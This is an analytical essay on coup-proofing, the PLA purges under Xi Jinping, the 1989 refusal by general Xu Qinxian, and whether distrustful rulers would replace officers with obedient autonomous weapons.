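Quinlivan found five common elements in how these regimes protected themselves. They gave the posts that matter most in a coup to people with family, ethnic or religious ties to the ruler. They built a second army alongside the regular one, and several security agencies that watched the army and each other. They also encouraged technical skill in the regular army and found the money for all of this.

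Syria's second army hurt it in the 1973 war with Israel. Shortly before the war, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led the attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to its Republican Guards and to two divisions that it held back, so the three divisions that opened the attack had surprise and a careful plan but not the best tanks. The Guards seem to have lost many of their T-62s on the third day, when two battalions attacked on their own.

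Units like Iraq's Republican Guard may be good individually. Quinlivan argues that coup-proofing weakens an army at a higher level, where commanders have to combine forces that answer to different people. Iraq's chief of staff, for example, later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

A rival army can also become a threat. When Asad fell ill in 1983, he began to suspect his brother Rifaat, whose Defense Companies were the largest force in Damascus. Asad brought in other units, and the two sides faced each other in the capital for weeks until the brothers met and Rifaat backed down.

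Quinlivan and Talmadge disagree about whether skilled officers threaten a ruler. Quinlivan argues that a trained officer makes a worse plotter because he plans properly. Such an officer sees that he must defeat the rival army that protects the ruler, concludes that he needs many units, and has to recruit more conspirators, any of whom may give him away. Talmadge replies that an officer who wins battles also wins the loyalty of his troops, so frightened rulers get rid of such men. Quinlivan's argument depends on there being a rival army, so a ruler without one has more reason to fear a talented colonel.

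### Two Vietnamese armies

Talmadge tested her argument on North and South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975. Both were poor, rural, authoritarian states that had emerged from French rule, and politicians interfered heavily in both armies. They differed in how much their rulers had to fear from their own officers.

South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, survived an attempted coup in 1960 and was overthrown in another in 1963. In 1957 the head of the American advisory group reported that efficient officers were being removed from their posts and reassigned. Diem bypassed the general staff by sending orders from the palace to corps and division commanders, and he kept separate chains of command for the paratroopers, marines and rangers. His brother's secret party had so many informers in headquarters that some generals hesitated to plan real operations with their own staffs. The generals who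 ruled after Diem had taken part in plots themselves. In the first half of 1969, two thirds of the army's manoeuvre battalions did no training.

North Vietnam had a single ruling party, no history of coups, and leaders who often held senior posts in both the Party and the army. It promoted officers largely on military skill, trained its units realistically, and encouraged them to share information and discuss their failures. Even small units had political officers, but in combat these officers answered to the commander. The PLA's commissar has equal authority with the commander, so North Vietnam's example is better evidence for political control of an army than for dual command.

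Talmadge acknowledges that nationalism and the experience of fighting the French also helped the North. Two states are also a small sample for a theory. Her best evidence is the southern army's 1st Division, which was stationed near the northern border. It faced heavy attacks there and was too far from Saigon to be much use in a coup. It received a capable commander who chose his battalion commanders for their records and trained them regularly. Neither southern society nor the regime had changed, so the division's situation most likely explains these practices.

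### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs an army to defend him against foreign enemies and rebels, but an army strong enough to do that is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma.

In a hypothetical example, a ruler can have either a weak army or a strong one. His chance of survival is his chance of avoiding defeat multiplied by his chance of avoiding a coup.

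| Situation | Avoids defeat | Avoids a coup | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong enemy, weak army | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Strong enemy, strong army | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Weak enemy, weak army | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Weak enemy, strong army | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The ruler should choose the strong army when facing the strong enemy, even though that army is much more likely to overthrow him. He should choose the weak army when facing the weak enemy, because the strong one would add little to his safety from defeat. With these figures, he should accept a coup risk of up to about 24 percent to get a strong army against the strong enemy, but only about 7 percent against the weak one.

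Saddam Hussein seems to have accepted a greater risk of a coup in order to fight Iran more effectively. Early in the war, the Republican Guard was a small force for protecting the regime. By 1987 his government feared that it might lose, and it expanded the Guard from about seven brigades to 28, transferring competent officers and drafting college students into it. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) attributes the Iraqi army's improvement late in the war to changes in how Saddam saw the threats he faced. He still worried about coups, and a Guard division apparently stayed in or near Baghdad when Iraq fought the American-led coalition over Kuwait in 1991.

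The calculation assumes that coups and military defeats are independent and equally fatal to a ruler. But Saddam and Asad kept power after military defeats, and a ruler who expects to survive a lost war has less reason to want a strong army. Talmadge adds that coups happen quickly, while wars and rebellions usually leave a ruler time to respond. She therefore expects that rulers with serious reason to fear a coup will almost always guard against it first, even when they also have dangerous enemies. The hope of machines that can fight but never plot appeals to such a ruler because he would not have to choose between preventing a coup and having a strong army.

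Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that this account leaves out another way for an army to betray its ruler, which is to fail to defend him against rebels or protesters. A competent army will often survive intact under the next government, so its officers have less reason to fight for the present one. Paine thinks dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason, more than for the risk of a coup.

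Suppose the strong enemy in the example is a rebel movement, and the strong army would stand aside one time in five while the weak army would always fight. The ruler's chance of surviving with the strong army then falls from 0.77 to 0.61, below the 0.69 he has with the weak army. If the strong army stood aside only one time in twenty, the ruler would still prefer it. Paine argues that a competent army is reliable only against radical movements that would destroy the whole elite, including the generals, so rulers seldom put competence first.

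Coup-proofing may not even make rulers much safer. Talmadge cites research by Erica De Bruin, who found that rival forces did not reduce the number of coup attempts, although fewer succeeded. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, an article on the Middle East and North Africa between 1950 and 2013, concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing keeps rulers in office longer but that their general risk of a coup stays high. Albrecht and Eibl (2018), who studied the same region, found that the best protection depends on whether senior commanders or lower-ranking combat officers are plotting.

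Coup-proofing may also leave a ruler with bad advice. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models a ruler who chooses how well informed his adviser will be, from no better than a coin toss to certain. A well-informed adviser knows when the ruler is vulnerable and betrayal would be worthwhile, while a poorly informed one cannot tell and stays loyal. A ruler who has repressed his opponents has more to fear from losing power, so he picks less-informed advisers and makes more mistakes. The mathematical model does not prove why Russia invaded, but it shows that a ruler can end up badly informed through a series of rational choices, even if nobody around him is disloyal.

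### How well China fits

China looks more like North Vietnam than like Iraq or Syria. Talmadge expects states with one well-organised ruling party to face little danger of a coup, and cites China's armies in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962 as communist forces that organised themselves for war. According to Mattingly, Chinese military leaders have never attempted a coup to bring down the Communist regime, though they have played important parts in struggles among its leaders.

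The Party relies more on institutions that soldiers and civilian politicians share than on a rival army. In recent years, current and former PLA officers have made up about a fifth of the Party's Central Committee, a body of around 200 members that helps choose the top leadership. Provincial politicians also sit on military committees. When Xi ran Zhejiang province from 2002 to 2007, he was first Party secretary of its military district and attended almost one workshop on military affairs a month. Officers who belong to the ruling party and depend on it for their careers have less to gain from its fall than the generals Paine describes. The People's Armed Police, the closest thing to a rival force, answers to the CMC, as the PLA does.

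The PLA does use some of the other methods. It has political officers throughout, and loyalty influences promotion. In 1973, Mao made eight regional commanders swap posts, which separated them from the troops and officials they had worked with for years. But the PLA does not restrict its units' training as South Vietnam did, and it holds exercises to correct the five incapables.

Scholars disagree about whether China's military promotions amount to coup-proofing. Talmadge argued in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that China in recent years had little reason to adopt such practices, and Mattingly disagrees. He collected data on the careers of more than 1,200 senior officers and focused on 674 who served between 1978 and 2019. He counted an officer as tied to a paramount leader if the officer had served in the same military region or district while the future leader held one of its Party or mobilization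 posts. Officers with such a tie were 19 percentage points more likely to join the Central Committee, which nearly doubled their chance. Officers with combat experience were 31 points more likely to join.

These results describe leaders who want officers to be both loyal and competent, whereas Diem's successors weeded out competent men. Mattingly also finds that the balance between loyalty and competence shifts. Around the leadership splits and protests of 1987 to 1989 and the fall of the politician Bo Xilai in 2012, the share of generals on the Central Committee with ties to a top leader rose from 21 to 39 percent. During the tensions over Taiwan that began in the late 1990s, the share with combat experience rose from 6 to 23 percent.

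Mattingly's finding that Chinese leaders turn to loyalists when they face domestic threats is shaky. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced all the main results from his data. But when they identified the years of domestic threat by other methods, the results changed in size and even in direction. The results on foreign threats kept their direction more consistently. Because the study has only two main periods of domestic threat, the results depend heavily on which years a researcher includes. A safer conclusion is that personal ties and combat experience both help an officer's career.

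Personal ties may also matter less than they did. In *The Decline of Factions in the PLA*, Mattingly used more than 12,000 appointments to show that promotion networks were much less important under Xi than under Hu Jintao.

Chinese leaders may worry more about other politicians than about generals. *Networks of coercion* (Jost and Mattingly, 2025) maps the ties between China's civilian and military elites from 1927 to 2014, using the postings of 34,140 officers. Civilians with strong military ties were more likely to reach the Central Committee but less likely to reach the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top, especially if they were outside the leader's own network. This makes sense if a leader fears a rival whom the army might support.

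Xi may also distrust officers he doesn't expect to attempt a coup. A general who sells promotions is corrupt, and one who quietly delays an order to attack is disobedient, but neither is trying to seize power. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead it into Beijing against the protesters. He betrayed the leadership in the second way Paine describes, by declining to defend it.

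The remedies for these problems differ, and some conflict. Auditors and inspectors can catch a general who takes bribes. Rival chains of command make a coup harder but disobedience easier to hide, because each commander can blame a confusing order. A ruler who mainly wants his orders carried out needs a short, clear chain of command. It is unclear from the recent purges which problem the leadership fears most. The early waves fell mainly on officers responsible for procurement and personnel, according to China Leadership Monitor, while War on the Rocks counts many operational commanders among those removed.

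Coup-proofing does not always conflict with delegating decisions to machines. A ruler who fears a coup would want no armed unit near the capital to act without his permission, whether people or software controlled it. He might worry far less about giving drones wide discretion in the western Pacific, much as the South Vietnamese government worried less about its 1st Division. A ruler whose main worry is disobedience would care more about whether the drones attack when ordered.

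### Who buys armed drones

*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) examined which countries pursued and obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. Until 2010 a country's type of regime made no significant difference, though autocracies might have bought armed drones sooner than democracies if distrust of officers made rulers want unmanned weapons. From 2011 non-democracies became significantly more likely to obtain armed drones, which the study attributes to China's entry into the export market.

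The timing suggests that the supply of drones mattered more than any special demand from autocrats. Autocrats also distrusted their generals before 2011, but there were fewer drone suppliers then. The finding also concerns countries that buy drones, so it is weak evidence about China, which makes its own.

Many buyers had a more obvious use for the drones than replacing unreliable officers. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020), in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, mention strikes by Nigeria on Boko Haram, by Iraq on Islamic State and by Turkey on Kurdish militants inside Turkey. An earlier article by Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, predicted that states would keep using drones against terrorists and domestic opponents.

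The armed drones in these studies typically had crews on the ground who chose the targets, so buying one did not delegate that decision to a machine, and the ruler still had to trust an officer with the drone. Comparing democracies with non-democracies also puts China in the same group as Saddam's Iraq, though their leaders had very different reasons to fear their armies. A study of autonomous weapons would test the idea better if it compared regimes by their risk of a coup and recorded which decisions each army left to the machine.

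## What the purges show about trust in commanders

Since 2023 the Party has expelled, dismissed or apparently investigated most of the PLA's top generals. Nobody outside Xi's circle can measure how much he fears his officers, so the substitution argument relies on these purges as evidence that he does not trust them.

### From Gutian to the October 2026 plenum

In 2014 Xi held a conference on political work at Gutian, the town in Fujian where a 1929 meeting had established the Party's control over the Red Army. Wuthnow (2026), in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, describes Xi's message as a call to return to austere roots. An anti-corruption campaign was already under way. By March 2015 an official report had named 31 serving or retired generals whom the authorities had punished. Most were fairly junior generals in obscure regional posts, though the list included a former CMC vice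 chairman, Xu Caihou.

In 2015 and 2016 Xi also abolished the General Political Department and divided supervision of officers among a department for political work, a discipline commission and the military courts. This was supposed to give the chairman several sources of information about the PLA.

The current purge began in July 2023 with the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear and conventional missiles. In June 2024 the Party expelled two former defence ministers, Li Shangfu and Wei Fenghe, for soliciting huge sums of money. That month Xi gathered senior officers at Yan'an, Mao's wartime headquarters, and told them to "eradicate the soil" in which corruption grows.

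After the Yan'an meeting, the purge spread to more of the PLA. Wuthnow worked from a US Defense Department list of 43 officers who fell between 2023 and December 2025. Of the 15 who fell before the meeting, 13 came from the Rocket Force or the department that develops and buys the PLA's weapons. Of the 25 who fell afterwards, 21 came from other parts of the PLA, and 16 were operational commanders. The dates for the other three are unclear.

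In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a CMC vice chairman, and Miao Hua, who ran political work for the whole PLA. Eight of the nine belonged to the Central Committee, according to *Live* (2025), a Hong Kong Baptist University news feed on the committee's plenum, or full meeting, that month. At the plenum, Zhang Shengmin, the PLA's chief discipline inspector, became a CMC vice chairman.

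On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were under investigation. PLA Daily accused them of having "seriously trampled on and undermined" Xi's authority as chairman, as translated in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026). In late August state media reported that Zhang had been removed from the state's version of the commission, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). On 21 September the Politburo, the Party's top governing body, expelled both men. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports findings that they had formed self-serving cliques, been disloyal and dishonest to the Party, and taken bribes for promotions.

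A plenum confirmed the expulsions at the end of October, along with many others. 星島日報's *中共五中全會閉幕 張升民增選為政治局委員 34名中委及候補中委被撤銷* (2026) reported that 34 people lost their seats on the Central Committee. Other reports counted 33 expulsions because the plenum, according to its official communiqué, reviewed 34 cases and confirmed 33 expulsions from the Party. The remaining person, Li Yunze, lost his Party posts but not his membership. Only 16 of the 34 were military cases, which the CMC had handled, and all 16 ended in expulsion. The Party's central discipline commission had handled the other 18, which included the civilians.

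The plenum also promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, but he and Xi remained the CMC's only members, as ABC News reported. Zhang Shengmin spent his career as a political officer in the missile forces and then in Beijing. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, Taylor Fravel calls the commission "organizationally decapitated".

Plenums rule only on members and alternates of the Central Committee, so their lists leave out many fallen officers. Lin and colleagues compiled a wider count for a CSIS database, which covers full generals, lieutenant generals and their naval equivalents up to 20 February 2026. They found 36 officers officially purged since 2022 and another 65 who had missed important meetings they should have attended, for a total of 101 confirmed and possible purges. Absence is an imperfect sign, since one theatre commander disappeared, came back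 and only later lost his post. But the October plenum expelled fourteen officers besides Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, so many of the absences probably did mean trouble.

Of the 35 officers Xi himself promoted to full general from 2020 onwards, 29 had been officially or possibly purged by February 2026. In the earlier campaign, by contrast, the most senior targets were men his rival Jiang Zemin had appointed.

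### Four explanations

Chinese officials attribute the purges to corruption and disloyalty. Foreign analysts also cite factional struggle and disagreement over the PLA's readiness for war. If one of these were the main cause, it should be visible in which officers are removed and who replaces them.

| Explanation | Who should fall | Who should replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Officers with contracts or promotions to sell, whoever their friends are | Officers with clean records, often from outside the tainted departments |
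| Disloyalty to Xi | Officers with enough standing or followers to resist him, honest or not | Safe officers without a following, even if they are less able |
| Factional struggle | Officers who rose together, while their rivals survive | Members of the winning faction |
| Disagreement over readiness | Commanders who prepare the PLA for war, above all over Taiwan | Abler commanders if Xi blames poor work, more compliant ones if he blames dissent |

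Corruption best explains how the purge began. Missile contracts offer plenty of chances for bribery, and all four past commanders of the Rocket Force have been purged. Officials accused Li, who had run weapons procurement, of having "polluted" that sector. Corruption can also explain some of the later cases, because senior commanders influence promotions and can sell them.

If bribery is as common as the purge suggests, it gives Xi grounds to remove almost any general but does not explain why he removes a particular one. Wuthnow, who thinks the purges are mainly a clean-up, believes Xi has spared good performers even if they benefited from corruption on the way up. If he is right, something besides corruption decides who stays.

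Disloyalty is a more plausible explanation for Zhang Youxia's purge than for any other. He was a longtime confidant of Xi and the son of a revolutionary hero. After He Weidong's removal, Zhang and Liu were the only CMC members left with operational expertise. A ruler worried about rivals might well have feared Zhang, even if Zhang was honest. His fall left a discipline inspector as the senior officer, as one would expect if Xi wanted someone without a following among the troops.

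Few of the other fallen officers could have challenged Xi. Wuthnow found that only a handful of the 43 had notable career ties to Zhang, and none had served with him in the 13th Group Army. Guoguang Wu, whom Wuthnow cites, argues that Xi follows a "Stalin logic" and keeps the army in upheaval to guard against real and imagined enemies. That may be true, but it is hard to test because it could explain the purge of any officer.

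The official wording leaves the reason for Zhang's purge unclear. *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (Ruberry, 2026) quotes a description of the charge of forming cliques and factions as "unprecedented", which suggests that Xi saw Zhang as a political problem. But "disloyal and dishonest to the Party" could mean that a general plotted against Xi, or only that he hid his bribes from investigators. The September findings cover corruption, disloyalty and cliques together, so they fit almost any theory.

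The factional account usually sets a "Fujian clique" around He Weidong and Miao Hua against an old guard around Zhang Youxia. Wuthnow found that 18 of the 43 officers had some career connection to He Weidong and ten had one to Miao. Wuthnow also lists seven who had held senior posts in the Eastern Theater Command around the time He Weidong commanded it. The plenums of October 2025 and October 2026 confirmed the expulsion of five of those seven.

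That cluster is real, but it covers only part of the purge. Wuthnow counted an officer as connected to He if the two had served in the same command or region at the same time. The PLA has only five theatre commands, so generals with long careers will often overlap by chance. Apart from Miao, only two officers on the list came from Fujian. He's own commissar in the Eastern Theater, He Ping, had not been purged when Wuthnow wrote. The old guard did not win either, because Zhang came under investigation three months after He's expulsion.

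Two accounts attribute the purges to disagreement over readiness. In Wuthnow's account, Xi is removing officers who failed to prepare the PLA for the goals he set for 2027, which include the ability to defeat Taiwan. An official circular for 2025 told discipline inspectors to concentrate on combat readiness, including unrealistic combat training. Of the 43 officers, 29 were senior operational commanders. Wuthnow suggests that inspectors may have caught He and his associates concealing poor preparation, but has no direct evidence.

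In the other version, which Jaehwan Lim attributes to some analysts, Zhang and Liu clashed with Xi over the pace of modernisation, arguing that the PLA could not learn to fight jointly on a political timetable. Neither PLA Daily nor Xinhua gave this as a reason, but they would be unlikely to publish it even if it were true. The two versions have opposite implications for trust, because an officer who hides his unit's weakness gives Xi a reason to distrust what his generals report, whereas the removal of an officer who reported it would mean that Xi distrusted someone trustworthy.

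Lin and colleagues found that 61 percent of the serving officers in their database came from the operational side. Without knowing the operational share of all senior posts, one cannot tell whether Xi singled out operational commanders or whether they make up most of the purged officers because they hold most senior posts.

A similar problem affects every attempt to infer the motives for the purges from officers' careers. Of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or have reached that rank since, Lin and colleagues list 41 as purged or possibly purged. When almost every general is purged, any trait common among the generals will also be common among those purged. A researcher would learn more from the survivors, but there are too few to compare. Besides Zhang Shengmin, Lin and colleagues name only three full generals or admirals who were available for promotion to the CMC in February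 2026, and two of those had reached the rank only the previous December.

The replacements provide a little more evidence. Those two officers, Yang Zhibin and Han Shengyan, both from the air force, took over the Eastern and Central Theater Commands. In *The Danger in the Middle*, an article on how the purges affect the risk of war, Wuthnow (2026) presents Yang as an example of a better-qualified generation because he had been deputy commander in three theatres. By August, newly promoted full generals had taken charge of more key commands, while many other senior posts apparently still had acting or unconfirmed holders, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

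So far Xi seems to want professionally skilled commanders in the theatres and politically safe ones beside him in Beijing. Yang (2026), in *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA*, expected him to put loyalty before competence when refilling the CMC, but Xi has not refilled it. Lim pointed out in August that a single plenum was enough to do so, yet the October plenum left the seats empty. This lends some support to Lim's suggestion that Xi no longer needs a working commission, or that he accepts the damage to readiness in exchange for political reliability. Xi may also be waiting for the Party congress in the second half of 2027, since leaders usually appoint a new commission at a congress.

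No single explanation fits every officer purged. Most likely, a corruption inquiry into missiles spread through the PLA as each case exposed others, and political fears were decisive in at least Zhang Youxia's case. Lin and colleagues also hold that corruption alone cannot explain the extent of the purges. Under any of the four explanations, though, Xi's method of choosing generals had failed, since he had appointed so many of the generals he removed.

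### Whether the damage will last

Wuthnow expects the worst disruption to last a year or two. Xi has to find new commanders, and the offices that would normally vet them have lost their leaders too. Wuthnow argues that a better-educated generation with more experience of joint command will be in place by the late 2020s. He considers that period the most dangerous because those officers will be competent enough to make Xi confident but too weak politically to warn him against a war over Taiwan.

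Rob Pierce, whose argument Lim summarises, thinks the system itself keeps producing reasons for more purges. He also predicts that officers afraid of visible failure will script their exercises and inflate their reports. Christopher Nye, who replied to Wuthnow in War on the Rocks, fears lasting harm because the PLA lacks the institutions to work well without informal networks. He argues that removing those networks will isolate officers rather than make them professional, and that Xi will make decisions based on information that no longer reflects reality.

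Suppose an army brigade urgently needs air cover and the formal request will take an hour. If its commander knows someone on the air staff from an earlier posting, a phone call could get the aircraft in ten minutes. After the purge that friend is gone, and the commander may hesitate to get to know the replacement. Yang warns that officers may now fear that frequent contact will look like forming a clique, one of the offences the Party attributed to Zhang and Liu. The brigade would then wait an hour for its aircraft, if it got them at all. Better-educated officers would not solve this unless they also felt free to call one another.

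Wuthnow and Pierce disagree less than they seem to. Wuthnow also expects corruption and concealment to return after Xi, because the PLA will still be policing itself. He describes the Discipline Inspection Commission as the one part of the supervisory system that the purge had not touched. But Lin and colleagues list two of its leaders among those purged or possibly purged, so the purge may have reached the inspectors too. The history since Gutian also supports Pierce. Xi punished two former vice chairmen in his first campaign, then found similar corruption among men he had promoted himself.

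The best evidence of the purges' near-term effects comes from exercises around Taiwan. In 2024 the PLA launched two large ones, each within three or four days of the event that provoked it. In April 2025, after the Eastern Theater Command had lost several leaders, the PLA took 19 days to respond and the exercise was hastily organised. In December, when the command had a new leader, it took 12 days and the exercise looked more like those of 2024. Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 in 2024 to six in 2025, and the more complex ones, which combine several services, stopped.

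This pattern fits Wuthnow's view that filling the posts repairs much of the damage. The evidence is thin, though, because there are only two exercises a year and Beijing may have had diplomatic reasons to wait. Lin and colleagues also found that the PLA's overall activity around China rose in 2025, so routine operations continued without most of the usual commanders. Exercises cannot settle the dispute with Pierce and Nye, because a scripted exercise can look as impressive as a real one. The CMC's own rules against fabricated training results suggest that Pierce and Nye's worry is plausible.

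Wuthnow expects Xi to have commanders he can work with by the end of the decade. If that happens, a shortage of trusted people will then be a poor reason to hand decisions to machines. If Nye is right, the shortage will last, but so will the bad information that any machine would have to work from.

### Generals, operators and machines

The purges are evidence about trust in generals. CSIS's database stops at lieutenant general because public information is too poor below that rank, so it cannot show whether Xi trusts a destroyer's captain or a lieutenant at a drone console. The Party also investigates lower ranks, and according to Wuthnow it investigated more than 4,000 officers ranked lieutenant colonel or above between 2013 and 2015. But a bribery inquiry from a decade ago is little evidence of whether those officers would fire when ordered.

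Generals and lieutenants can also do different kinds of harm. A general can sell promotions, gather followers, delay an order or hide an entire theatre's bad news. A lieutenant operating a weapon can refuse to fire or fire at the wrong ship, but he has no posts to sell and commands nobody who could threaten Xi. A ruler who distrusts his generals might therefore rely more on lieutenants and send them orders directly, as "skip echelon" command would allow. That would centralise decisions without delegating any to software.

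Xi has so far responded by replacing officers with other officers. In February 2026, Lin and colleagues found that only 11 of 52 key posts had permanent holders, but acting commanders and commissars filled 23 more. AI may also be meant to make up for the lost commanders, but the PLA was already pursuing intelligentization three years before the first Rocket Force generals were purged.

Losing trust in a general also gives Xi no evidence that a machine is reliable. Suppose he once thought a general had a 90 percent chance of carrying out a difficult order properly, and now thinks the chance is 70 percent. He should prefer a machine only if he believes it would do better than 70 percent.

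The purge may even be evidence against delegating decisions to machines. It began with the people who bought and commanded China's most advanced weapons, amid rumours of missiles filled with water instead of fuel. In 2024 a new nuclear submarine sank at a shipyard in Wuhan, which Lin and colleagues connect to the navy's procurement troubles. Wuthnow argues that Xi cannot be sure that inspectors have found all the corruption or that critical systems now work. The military would buy autonomous drones through the same kind of contracts, and its officers would supervise the tests, so if bribery made Xi doubt the missiles, he has reason to doubt the drones too.

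## The argument that obedient machines can replace distrusted officers

If Xi has reason to doubt his drones as well as his generals, the substitution argument has to explain why he would choose the drones. It does so by treating the two doubts as different in kind. A drone may fail, and engineers can look for the fault. A general may want something the ruler does not want, and may hide it for thirty years. In full, the argument has four premises:

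1. The ruler distrusts his officers' loyalty or their competence.
2. A machine obeys whoever controls it.
3. A machine can do enough of the officer's work.
4. The ruler values what he gains this way above the risks the machine brings.

Lin and colleagues list about a hundred senior officers as purged or possibly purged, so it is easy to accept the premise that China's leaders distrust their generals. But distrust can mean doubting that an officer is loyal enough to carry out an order or doubting that he is competent enough to do it. In Wuthnow's reading of the purges, Xi worries a good deal about whether the army can fight.

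### Soldiers, staff officers and generals

The argument changes depending on whom the machine replaces. A soldier ordered to fire into a crowd may refuse. To replace him, the ruler needs a machine that can hold a street, tell people apart and use a weapon. The ruler may tolerate many mistakes from it because he wants to be nearly certain that it will fire.

A staff officer might plan a river crossing without noticing that the far bank is too soft for tanks. Software could catch the mistake using only maps and reports, so staff officers are probably the easiest to replace. But the officer was already trying to obey, so the software's obedience adds nothing, and the ruler gains only if the software plans better than the officer did.

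A plotting general is dangerous because people follow him. If software took over command of his 40,000 troops but he stayed on at the garrison, he could still telephone his old brigade commanders if he was popular. The ruler might gain more by leaving the general in his post and automating some of the units below him, so that their tanks and drones move only with a code from the capital. Guarding against a plotting general therefore partly means replacing his soldiers, which is far harder for machines than drafting plans.

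### The general who refused in 1989

The best-documented Chinese case of the refusal that rulers fear is that of Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army. A video of his trial surfaced in November 2025, and Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives an English transcript. On 18 May 1989 Xu left the hospital to receive an order at the headquarters of the Beijing Military Region. The region's political commissar, Liu Zhenhua, and other leaders told him that the CMC wanted 15,000 of his men in the capital by the 20th, with ammunition and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, to enforce martial law against the protests. Xu asked what "other weapons" meant and was told heavy machine guns.

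He then objected that the protests were a mass political movement, which the leaders should settle mainly by political means. If they had to use force, he argued, the police and the People's Armed Police should be enough, and the field army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He said that battle lines are clear in war, but that in Beijing "good people and bad people are mixed together", and asked how anyone could carry out such a task. He refused to lead the troops himself and told his superiors that they had appointed him and could dismiss him.

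Liu testified that Xu had also called it inappropriate to issue such an order in the Party's name. Saying so would have challenged the principle that the Party commands the gun. Xu denied in court that he had said it. He said he had only suggested that the Politburo, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the CMC discuss the matter properly, and that the legislature could discuss it too.

After his refusal, and under pressure from Liu, Xu passed the order by secure telephone to Wang Fuyi, the political commissar of the 38th Group Army. He told the court that the unit should "resolutely execute" the order, though he was unwilling to take part himself. The judges sentenced him to five years in prison, according to the Independent Chinese PEN Center. The deployment went ahead without him, and on 3 and 4 June soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people, or thousands by some estimates, according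 to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*.

A machine force would have changed little about whether the order went through. Xu's refusal deprived the Party of one commander, but the leadership could telephone another senior officer, because the system of dual leadership by commanders and commissars was designed to provide one. Xu's defence lawyer called his conduct "passive non-execution", as opposed to obstructing the troops or inciting them to rebel.

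A machine force would have mattered much more if the refusal had spread. If Wang, the division commanders and the tank crews had also refused, the leaders would have had nobody to carry out their order. The prosecutor plainly had this danger in mind when he read out foreign news reports of Xu's defiance and leaflets from Tiananmen Square that called him a "Hero of Democracy". Robots would not refuse an order because another robot had failed to carry it out. This is a ruler's strongest reason to want machines in place of soldiers, and it applies far more to crowds in his own capital than to enemy ships in the western Pacific.

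Using machines would not have answered Xu's practical question, though. Someone would have had to write a rule for whom to shoot, perhaps anyone who blocked a vehicle after two warnings. Soldiers in 1989 could make such choices street by street, but leaders using machines would have had to choose in advance and in writing, and they could not have blamed the result on frightened conscripts. They would also have needed machines that could clear barricades and hold junctions for days, which is much harder than shooting.

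Xu's refusal was also a form of advice, which a force that cannot refuse does not give, though engineers could build some of it back in. In *Military AI*, Probasco and Jang (2025) start from the My Lai massacre of 1968, when the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed among soldiers who were murdering Vietnamese villagers. He told his crew to shoot the Americans if they fired on the people he was rescuing. Probasco and Jang imagine a drone in his place. It might only warn the soldiers below that it sees civilians, or report them to higher headquarters if they ignored it, or threaten to fire. An obedient machine could therefore object if whoever controls it wanted objections, but a ruler who turned to machines because a general had once refused an order would be unlikely to want them.

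### From killer robots to AI-enabled coups

The idea that machines might free rulers from relying on reluctant soldiers is older than the debate about the PLA. Human Rights Watch's *Ban ‘Killer Robots’ Before It’s Too Late* (2012) warned that autocrats could turn fully autonomous weapons, which would feel no compassion, on their own people. It described a risk of abuse but gave no reason to expect autocrats to want such weapons more than other governments do.

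In a speech published by the think tank CNAS (2015), Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary, hypothesised that authoritarian regimes "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they see people as the weak link and do not trust them. His only evidence was the Soviet plan for a fully automated system to find and strike targets. The contrast with authoritarian regimes also helped him make the case for his own department's programme, which he presented as building on the initiative of Americans who had grown up in a democracy.

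In a 2016 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Heather Roff explained why a ruler might want to replace human enforcers with autonomous weapons. She drew on a theory by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, in which a leader stays in power by rewarding a "winning coalition" of essential supporters. A ruler who governs by force must keep the people who apply that force content with money, status or favours, and they can still desert him. Autonomous weapons linked to systems that track people's movements and online activity would need no such rewards, and the ruler could use them to frighten his supporters into obeying instead of rewarding them.

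Roff herself raised the obvious objection that rulers need large institutions, and that the people in them want something in return for their support. She accepted that this was true of every regime so far, but replied that all of those regimes had to rely on human beings to terrorise the population, so their history cannot show what a ruler without that need would do. This is a fair answer to anyone who calls the idea impossible, but it does not show that the idea is likely. It also leaves open how many engineers and technicians such a ruler would still have to keep happy.

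A reader commenting on the article describes a more modest arrangement that looks easier to build. If riot-control robots need remote operators, the operators could be fewer than today's police and less exposed to danger. They could work in a handful of buildings, with a digital record of everything they do and a few armed loyalists to guard them. The ruler would get much of what he wants without delegating any decision to a machine, since the operators would still choose the targets. An autocrat's distrust of his soldiers is therefore weaker evidence that he would choose autonomous weapons than it first seems, because it might equally lead him to remote-controlled ones.

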